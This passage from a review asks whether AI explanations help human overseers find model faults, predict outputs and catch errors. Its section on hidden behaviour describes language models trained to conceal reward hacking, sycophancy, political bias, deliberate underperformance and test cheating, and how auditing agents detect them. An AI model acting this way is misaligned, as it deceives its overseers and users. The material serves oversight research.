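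The same methods did badly at revealing wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images and compared the map of each mislabelled image with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a person looking at the maps would hardly see a difference. Measuring training influence is a more natural way to find this kind of fault.

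Showing people that the model relied on the background was not enough to make them reject it. In the study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the attribution method, and 2 or 3 for the one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants remarked that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the model.

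### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known success for explanations is an experiment that Ribeiro and colleagues ran when they introduced LIME. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

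The students answered the same questions before and after they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy patches:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change in trust is limited evidence that the explanations helped the students detect the fault. They never judged a sound classifier, so they may have just become more suspicious in general. The second row is more convincing because the students named the actual fault. But no comparison group looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations, and the two mistakes were a strong hint. Nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw the explanations. The fault is also easy to see and name, which favors a method that highlights patches of the image.

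Ribeiro and colleagues ran two further experiments with the classifier that sorted posts into Christianity and atheism. Its fault arose naturally from misleading header words in the data. The original version scored 94.0 per cent on its own test data but only 57.3 per cent on a new collection of web pages. A cleaned version, trained with many of the misleading words removed, scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent. Anyone who judged the two by their test scores would have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online, who knew something about religion but weren't machine learning experts, were good at picking the better one when they saw explanations of both side by side.

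Other online participants tried to repair the original classifier by marking words in the explanations for deletion. After three rounds, lasting about 11 minutes in total, they had removed up to 200 words on average, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) recommends this kind of test, which measures how a model's performance changes after people act on its explanations. A better score is harder to dispute than a rating of trust. However, this repair was unusually easy because each faulty feature was a word that looked out of place in a debate about religion. Postcode would be harder to spot as a faulty feature in a loan model because it looks like ordinary business data.

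### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Someone overseeing a real model isn't told what kind of fault it has. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

The researchers planted three shortcuts (a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in models that estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis in knees or recognised breeds of dog. In training, each shortcut appeared only in images of one class, so a tag on a hand X-ray might always mean "pre-puberty". A model counted as faulty if adding the shortcut to images of other classes switched more than 85 per cent of the predictions to that class. It counted as sound if each shortcut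 switched fewer than 10 per cent.

They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attributions highlighted the tag and the stripes when the image contained them. All the methods had trouble with the blur.
- Concept methods measure how strongly a class depends on an idea that the user supplies. The one in the study, TCAV, takes a set of example images, such as X-rays with a tag, finds the direction in the network's internal representation that sets them apart, and measures how the class score responds to it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the faulty model looked the same as the sound one.
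- Training-influence rankings put more images with the shortcut near the top, provided that the image to be explained contained the shortcut as well.

In each case, the user has to choose an image that contains the fault or name the fault as a concept. An engineer who already suspects the tag can confirm her suspicion this way, but she could also paste a tag onto an X-ray and run the model again. An engineer who inspects untagged X-rays would have to notice something odd about their maps.

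The attribution methods also raised false alarms. When the researchers put tags on images and applied the methods to a sound model that did not rely on the tags, the maps still highlighted them. The maps' similarity to one that highlights only the tag was above 0.4 for every method and data set, and reached 0.81. TCAV was less prone to this error. People can also manipulate explanations, so a reassuring explanation may come from someone hiding a fault.

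One of the measurements is less negative than the paper's conclusion. For images without the tag, three of the four attribution methods produced maps for the sound and faulty models with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak to borderline on the paper's scale, so the maps did carry some trace of the fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. But an engineer normally has only one model and no sound version to compare it with, so she may not be able to see a difference that software can measure between two models.

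Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to study how they interpreted the explanations. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
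|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Feature attribution (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model, and only with a warning. A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an overseer who feels neutral about a faulty model is unlikely to stop it.

The explanations were still of some use. Among participants who had no warning, the median rating of the faulty model was one point lower with any of the three explanations than with none. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating of the sound model stayed at 4, which suggests some gain in sensitivity to the fault. With training influence, the median ratings of both models dropped to 3, so those participants became warier but did not tell the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure, and at least one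 result in the table is odd, since people who had a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty model.

The blur may be the closest of the three shortcuts to what overseers face in practice. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real model for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may not leave a mark as obvious as a tag or a patch of snow, so tests with visible shortcuts may overstate how well explanations work on natural faults.

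### A procedure for reading explanations

An overseer may also do better with the same explanation if she has a method for reading it. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew strategy games to find faults in an AI agent's reasoning, as distinct from the bad moves those faults caused. The agent played a game based on StarCraft II, in which it bought troops and buildings over as many as 40 rounds.

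All participants could watch the game and consult a full explanation of the agent's reasoning. One group also followed an after-action review, a debriefing procedure the US Army devised to assess human decisions. For each decision, a facilitator reviewed what was supposed to happen, and the participant then recorded what happened, why, and what to learn from it.

People who followed the procedure were on average almost six times as likely to find a given fault. Their reports were also more precise, so they weren't simply reporting faults more readily. Both groups had the explanation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the explanation helped. But it suggests that people leave much of an explanation unused when they have to devise their own procedure.

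### Hidden behaviour in language models

A language model can have far more kinds of fault than an image classifier, because its output can be any text. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue and conceal the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model's answers are scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams that started without knowing the objective found it. It also mentions another audit in which sending prompts and reading answers was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

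Results from four teams and one model can't show which tools helped, and no team can repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to audit, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. All had further training so that they would seldom disclose their behaviour.

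The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, since an overseer would still have to work out which guess to act on.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its runs with chat alone. The three best tools, none of which examines the model's internals, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. Each uses another language model to write a varied set of prompts, runs the audited model on all of them and gives the agent the results. The most successful one has the audited model continue raw text instead of using the chat format. These tools are a form of direct query in which the software also chooses what to change.

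Tools that read or alter a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, come closer to explanations. They helped a little on the easiest models, where the agent's success rate averaged 46.9 per cent across five such tools, against 40.2 per cent with chat alone. They made the agent slightly worse on the models trained more robustly against disclosure. With one tool, which altered the activations to make answers more honest, the overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

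A sparse autoencoder gave the agent relevant evidence about two models, but the agent made use of it for only one. This tool splits a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it displayed features related to regulation and to criticism of government. With this evidence, the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. For a model that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results, the tool displayed features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Something similar happened with the quality testers who noticed that a map highlighted the wrong part of the picture but recommended the model anyway.

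How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An organisation that tested its auditing tools only on the easiest type would be far too confident in them. Even the hardest type may be easier to audit than a model with a natural fault. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this sort changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representation, whereas a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. The auditor was a fairly small AI model, and a human expert might make better use of the same evidence.

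### Explanations of internal computation

An overseer could ask a language model to explain itself instead of inspecting it with separate tools. But simply prompting a model for an explanation often produces one that sounds plausible and may have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with training. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about the original model, using answers they could obtain by experiment. For example, if a direction in the original model's activations responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the copy should describe it as "city names".

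The copy's descriptions of features that were not in its training data scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions. Copying the description of the most similar feature from training scored 59, and an untrained model scored 40. A much larger related model, with 70 billion parameters, scored at most 74, and a model from another family that was similar in size to the copy scored 70. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. However, closely related models of the same size did just as well on this measure, so the advantage may come from similar internal representations.

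The reference descriptions' predictions of when a feature would be active had a correlation of only 0.43 with its real activity, so an explainer can match the descriptions closely and still miss much about the feature. The most useful question for an overseer was whether removing part of the input, such as a hint, would change the model's answer. Models again did better at explaining themselves than at explaining other models. But the researchers got the correct answers to this question by removing the hint and running the model again, and an overseer who can do that doesn't need the explanation.

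A related technique, the natural-language autoencoder, turns a model's activations into a paragraph of text and then tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. The text counts as a good explanation if the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether the quality of the reconstruction depends on the individual claims in the text. He changed one claim at a time into a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. A published autoencoder scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its reconstruction depended on only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 specific claims he tested.

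The true share is probably higher, since the test is insensitive. In a control where a topic was definitely present, the test detected it only 28 per cent of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the share would be 7 or 8 per cent, which is still small. The score held up under paraphrase but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to reflect the gist of a passage. An overseer who read that a model was processing a loan application from a certain district could probably rely on "loan application" but not on the district.

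Dingeto also built small artificial settings in which he knew the correct content of every activation. In all five runs with standard training, the two halves of the autoencoder developed a private code of false wording that the second half had learned to use as a signal. When he substituted a second half that had been trained separately, most of the code stopped working. To prevent such codes, he trains the original model so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. This worked in the artificial settings and partly on a small language model. But someone has to choose the facts in advance, so the problem of shortcuts that nobody suspects remains.

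A third approach uses circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers say carry out particular tasks. They check a circuit by replacing the output of everything else in the network with average values and seeing whether the model still gives the same answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a circuit also makes the same mistakes as the full model, which an overseer would need in order to understand a failure. These mistakes occurred naturally and were not planted.

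The main example is a task for GPT-2 small, an early language model. A sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the model has to continue with the other name. Four circuits that different methods had produced for this task gave the same answer as the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the sentences the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. When a circuit didn't reproduce the model's wrong answer, it usually gave the correct one, so the explanation didn't show the error.

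An average would hide this almost completely. In one test set, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 sentences. A circuit that matched every correct answer and none of the errors would still agree with the model 99.1 per cent of the time, much like the surrogate tree that left out postcode.

The gap between errors and correct answers does not appear on every task. On a task about completing the documentation of computer code, one circuit reproduced 69 per cent of the errors and 66 per cent of the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues narrowed the gap on the name task by adding some of the parts that a circuit had omitted. The share of errors it reproduced on new sentences rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, with almost no loss on the correct answers. They found the missing parts by searching on sentences that they already knew the model had answered wrongly.

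## Experiments on predicting what a model will do

Researchers often test whether explanations give people a working knowledge of a model by asking them to predict its output for a new input. This is called forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output after a given change to the input. In a forward test of the loan model, a person might see an applicant with a high income and low debt and predict the model's decision. In a counterfactual test, the person might see the refused applicant and predict what the model would decide if she lived in the favoured area.

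Someone who can predict a model's outputs in unfamiliar cases presumably knows something about how it decides. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, take correct predictions as a sign that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, regard prediction as only one of several abilities that make up understanding. They still consider it a minimum, because explanations that can't help people predict a simple classifier under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

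A careless test can make explanations look more useful than they are. LIME's output includes the model's predicted probability, so people who see the explanation of a test case can read off the answer. If the model is usually right, people can score well by solving the task themselves and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained cases separate from the test cases in forward simulation, and used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. They also measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations, since people can learn a lot from examples alone.

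### How correct an explanation has to be

Explanations can be partly wrong, and an overseer normally has no way to check. Baer and colleagues measured how much this matters by constructing the explanations themselves. Their 200 participants saw curves that a supposed AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve was a random zigzag with an added bump, which pointed up in class A and down in class B. The bump was hard to pick out because the zigzag had peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map highlighted the stretch of the curve that decided the class, but participants had to work out what to look for there. The researchers, not a real AI, set the classes when they generated the curves, so they knew exactly which stretch a correct explanation should highlight.

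One group saw the highlight in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered the bump. Everyone made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Correctness of the highlight | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
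|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100. At 70 per cent it had little room to fall further, and the researchers could rule out a drop of ten points or more between 70 and 55 per cent. The result for 85 per cent is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of almost 15 points. Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between real explanation methods, so developers would most like to see this comparison settled.

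Even perfect explanations helped only some people. In the 100 per cent group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, while many others stayed near chance. In the two lowest groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse explanations reduced the number of people who did well, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. A highlight that was 70 per cent correct still covered most of the bump, yet people who saw it did little better than chance. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether such a highlight was merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

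Some participants predicted well but did not correctly describe the pattern. Of the 23 best predictors in the 100 per cent group, 12 correctly described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. A few may have known the pattern but been unable to describe it, since wiggly curves are hard to put into words. But an overseer often needs to be able to describe the pattern correctly. For example, a loan officer who can predict every refusal but wrongly believes that the refusals are based on age will send the bank's engineers to look for the wrong fault.

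Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to whether they could predict the AI. About 40 per cent of the 70 per cent group and 37 per cent of the 55 per cent group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although hardly any of them could predict it. These ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations, and only moderately at best.

### Comparisons of real methods

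Earlier experiments used real explanation methods and had similarly modest results. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would classify a film review as positive, and others predicted whether a network would put a person's income above $50,000. Each student made predictions without explanations, then predicted the same cases again after seeing explanations.

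The study tested five methods, including LIME and anchors. A prototype method shows a typical example that the model treats as similar to the case, and a decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The fifth method combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
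|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME on income records and prototypes in counterfactual simulation. Neither result is very reliable, because 20 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce one significant result on average by chance. The margins of error are also wide, between 8 and 13 points either way, so the other methods may help even though the study didn't detect it. Students gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings for showing the model's reasons, but those explanations did not clearly improve their predictions. Across all methods, the study found no evidence that students predicted better when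 they rated an explanation highly.

One test case shows that a correct explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output on a changed input. The network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor for this output was the word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the output for a version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were also changed. Without "bittersweet", the anchor no longer applied, so it gave no information about the new output. The network classified the new version as negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were right after the students had seen explanations.

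Counterfactual explanations are better suited to such questions because they describe a change that reverses the output. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared them with causal explanations in an experiment with 127 people. Participants predicted whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. After each practice prediction, one group read a counterfactual, for instance that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 5. A second group read a causal explanation, "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units", and a control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then predicted new cases without feedback.

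Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6 per cent of the time, the causal group 61.4 per cent and the control group 59.0 per cent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it was about two extra correct answers in 40. The counterfactual group reported considerably more satisfaction and trust than the causal group, although the two groups predicted about equally well.

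People also predicted more accurately when the app asked them to consider a categorical feature (the drinker's gender or whether their stomach was full) than a continuous one, such as weight or the duration of drinking. With practice, they improved only on the categorical features. Warren and colleagues found no sign that this pattern depended on the explanations, and suggest that the number of possible values may be responsible. Gender had two values in the test material, while duration had 60. Software that searches for counterfactuals generally treats the two types alike, so it may well choose an explanation about the feature that people find harder to learn.

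Saliency maps for images did no better in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023), a small study of people with experience in machine learning. In one task, participants chose between two models meant to detect trains and buses. One of the models had learned from mislabelled data to detect cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's output.

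Some participants saw maps from SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Others saw an "oracle", an artificial map that followed simple rules and was designed to point strongly to the right answer, which should give a rough upper limit on how much any saliency map could help. Without explanations, people chose the right model 67.8 per cent of the time and correctly predicted the effect of blurring 56.9 per cent of the time. With the oracle available throughout, these figures were 75.6 and 68.1 per cent, but neither gain was significant. People who had SmoothGrad maps throughout chose the right model only 48.9 per cent of the time, a drop that just missed the study's strict threshold for significance.

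These results are weak evidence that saliency maps are useless, because each group seems to have had only about six people, judging by the reported percentages. An improvement of 8 or 11 points would be useful if a larger study confirmed it. The stronger evidence is that people who saw maps designed to give away the answer still got a quarter to a third of the questions wrong, and that they interpreted the maps in widely different ways.

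Participants' descriptions of the models gave mixed results. Of those with the oracle, 42 per cent mentioned that one model responded to cars or other vehicles, compared with 17 per cent of those without explanations. In the blurring task, however, 83 per cent of those without explanations noticed that blurring never turned a "no" into a "yes", compared with 33 per cent of those with the oracle and 13 per cent of those with real maps. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had a map for every picture concentrated on reading each one and missed patterns across pictures.

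### Whether the explanation contains the answer

When people fail to predict a model, either the explanation lacks the necessary information or they can't extract it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a machine-learning model, which they call an agent. The procedure has three steps:

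1. The researchers assemble many examples of what a participant would see, such as an applicant's details and an explanation, together with the right answer to the question.
2. They train the agent to predict the answer from this material.
3. They test it on new examples. Its accuracy measures how much the material reveals about the answer.

The loan model shows how an agent could fail. Suppose the question is whether the refused applicant's postcode affected the decision, and the explanation consists of Shapley values with (0, 0, 0) as the reference, which are +0.30 for income and zero for debt and postcode. A model with the same formula but no postcode term would give her the same score and the same explanation. If half the models in the test used postcode and half did not, neither an agent nor a person could do better than guess from this applicant's explanation.

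Chen and colleagues applied the method to forward simulation, finding errors in training data, and predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. For the last task, they changed the model from one example to the next so that the agent had to learn how to read explanations in general instead of memorising a single model. They report that when one explanation method helped the agents much more than another, the gap was similar for people. Im and colleagues object that the task about raising a feature was artificial, with only two variables, so the result may not apply to the choices developers face.

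The method is better at ruling out explanations than at approving them. If a well-designed agent learns nothing from thousands of examples, there is little point in showing the same material to people. But an agent that succeeds has had far more practice than any participant and has none of the human biases that distort interpretation. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against using the agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy, and suggest using the method to decide which explanations are worth testing with people. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the fully correct highlights marked everything participants needed, but more than half of the participants still got fewer than 16 of the 20 cases right.

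### Reading too much into an explanation

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The interviewees saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a SHAP feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. They generally read what was on the screen correctly. When a question went beyond what was shown, they seldom said they couldn't tell and instead made assumptions about how the explanation worked.

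Four of the nine used the size and sign of a feature's bar to infer how the score would respond if that feature changed, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important for the original score. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve and assumed that the curves for this applicant would hold for other applicants.

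Taking a local explanation for a general rule is probably the most dangerous of these mistakes for an overseer. For example, a loan officer may see that postcode is missing from a correct explanation for an applicant with a low income and low debt, and misread this to mean that the model always ignores postcode.

More explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. When the interviewees saw all three explanations side by side, many stuck with their favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told them how they had misread the first explanation.

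Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and provides an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, each of whom saw either feature attributions or curves. One group had no chatbot, one had a version that only pointed out what the explanation couldn't answer, and one had the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

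| | Feature attributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also provides another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People with the full chatbot did better on the four questions that the explanation did answer. For feature attributions, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent. This suggests that the chatbot didn't just teach people to choose "cannot tell" more often, which would probably have lowered their accuracy on these questions. A more serious limitation is that people with the full chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 minutes for those without one, so some of the benefit may come from extra time and practice. Even after this training, people wrongly answered more than a third of the questions that the explanation couldn't answer. The study measured how well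 people read explanations, not how well they judged the model's decisions.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

In forward simulation, a prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong. A participant can therefore get full marks without recognising the model's mistakes. The classifier that Baer and colleagues simulated never made a mistake, so their experiment could not test whether participants would have noticed one. They suggest that future studies vary the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately.

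A person can also score highly while missing something important about the model. A loan officer who thinks the model works like the income-and-debt surrogate will predict every applicant correctly except the one whom the model approves because of her postcode. Asking the officer what the model would do if that applicant lived elsewhere would expose the mistake, but the researcher would have to suspect that postcode mattered to ask this.

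*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in the same people. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its full formula or only its output. All four versions gave the same rounded predictions on ordinary flats, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

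People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its advice on ordinary flats no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Participants would have done better by following the advice more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last flat in the series was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the model's prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who could not, even though the formula showed the cause of the error. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

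The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people, rather than making them trust the prediction more because they could follow the arithmetic. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a note that pointed out the flat's unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Software could produce such a note without detecting the model's mistake, since it would only need to flag that few flats have more bathrooms than bedrooms.

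## Experiments on catching wrong outputs

In the experiments with New York flats, each participant had one badly wrong prediction to correct. Most experiments on catching errors use a longer series of cases. Participants see each case with an AI's output, with or without an explanation, and accept or override the output. Researchers count how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. They use these two rates to calculate people's sensitivity to errors (d′) and their response criterion (c), which is higher the more reluctant they are to reject outputs. Accuracy alone is not enough, because it can rise just because people accept more outputs from an AI that is usually right.

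In the experiments below, between a quarter and a half of the outputs were wrong, so that participants saw plenty of errors. Someone who sees an error in every other case may well be more alert than a moderator who sees one a day, and none of these experiments can show how long that alertness would last.

### Persuasion and cheaper checking

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), an influential early study, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An overseer who responds this way overrides fewer correct outputs but also catches fewer wrong ones.

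In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze. For example, following a route drawn through a large maze to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier than finding the way out. A chart of Shapley values doesn't give a loan officer an easy way to check a prediction, because she can't tell from the bars whether the applicant would repay.

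### Four kinds of explanation for the same loans

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared several kinds of explanation on one task. Their 288 participants, who mostly had little experience of lending, decided whether to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI. Another saw a model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy on test data. The remaining four groups saw all this and one kind of explanation:

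- the three most similar applicants in the training data
- SHAP values
- a rule found by the anchors algorithm
- three counterfactuals found by DiCE

Everyone first practised on eight other applications and learned the right answer after each one.

Accuracy was higher with SHAP values (p = 0.035) and with counterfactuals (p = 0.015), but neither result met the 0.01 threshold that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They report no such gain for similar applicants or rules. Even the two gains may not be due to the explanations. The stated baseline was the group without AI, and people who saw SHAP values also saw a prediction and a confidence score, which could have helped them even without the explanation.

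A follow-up analysis separated right predictions from wrong ones. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals increased reliance on the model when it was right, but their coefficients allow a different reading. If they coded the data in the usual way, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the prediction was wrong (+0.87 on the log-odds scale) and barely changed them when it was right (0.87 − 0.84 = +0.03). Participants would then have caught more errors without rejecting more correct predictions. A larger study would have to confirm this, because the analysis was exploratory, only three of the eight predictions were wrong, and the paper doesn't report each group's acceptance rates. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP values.

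Participants were bad at spotting the model's errors. They accepted about 69 per cent of the right predictions and 77 per cent of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of −0.22. A negative value means that people rejected right outputs more often than wrong ones. With only eight applications, this may reflect those particular cases more than people's ability. One reason for the result is that high stated confidence multiplied the odds that a participant agreed with the model by about 3.4, and the model was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions.

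### Explanations written by language models

An explanation from a chatbot is just more text from a language model, unlike SHAP values or counterfactuals. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how the model makes decisions.

An unfaithful explanation of this kind can still help people catch errors. A teacher can check a proof line by line without knowing how the student found it. An overseer can likewise treat a written explanation as an argument for the answer and look for flaws in it, though people may not do this in practice.

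*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. An answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links. The acceptance rates in the table come from the paper, and d′ and c follow from them by the standard formulas.

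| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Sensitivity starts below zero because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They wanted questions that most people could not answer from memory, so they kept only those that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Participants' intuition therefore tended to favour the wrong answer.

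The explanations mainly affected the criterion: people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, as in the work of Bansal and colleagues. They also asked fewer follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65 per cent of participants wrote a follow-up question if they saw only the answer, compared with 28 per cent if they saw an explanation. Explanations also made participants more confident in their own final answers. For an overseer, asking fewer questions may matter as much as accepting more errors, because people often discover mistakes by asking follow-up questions.

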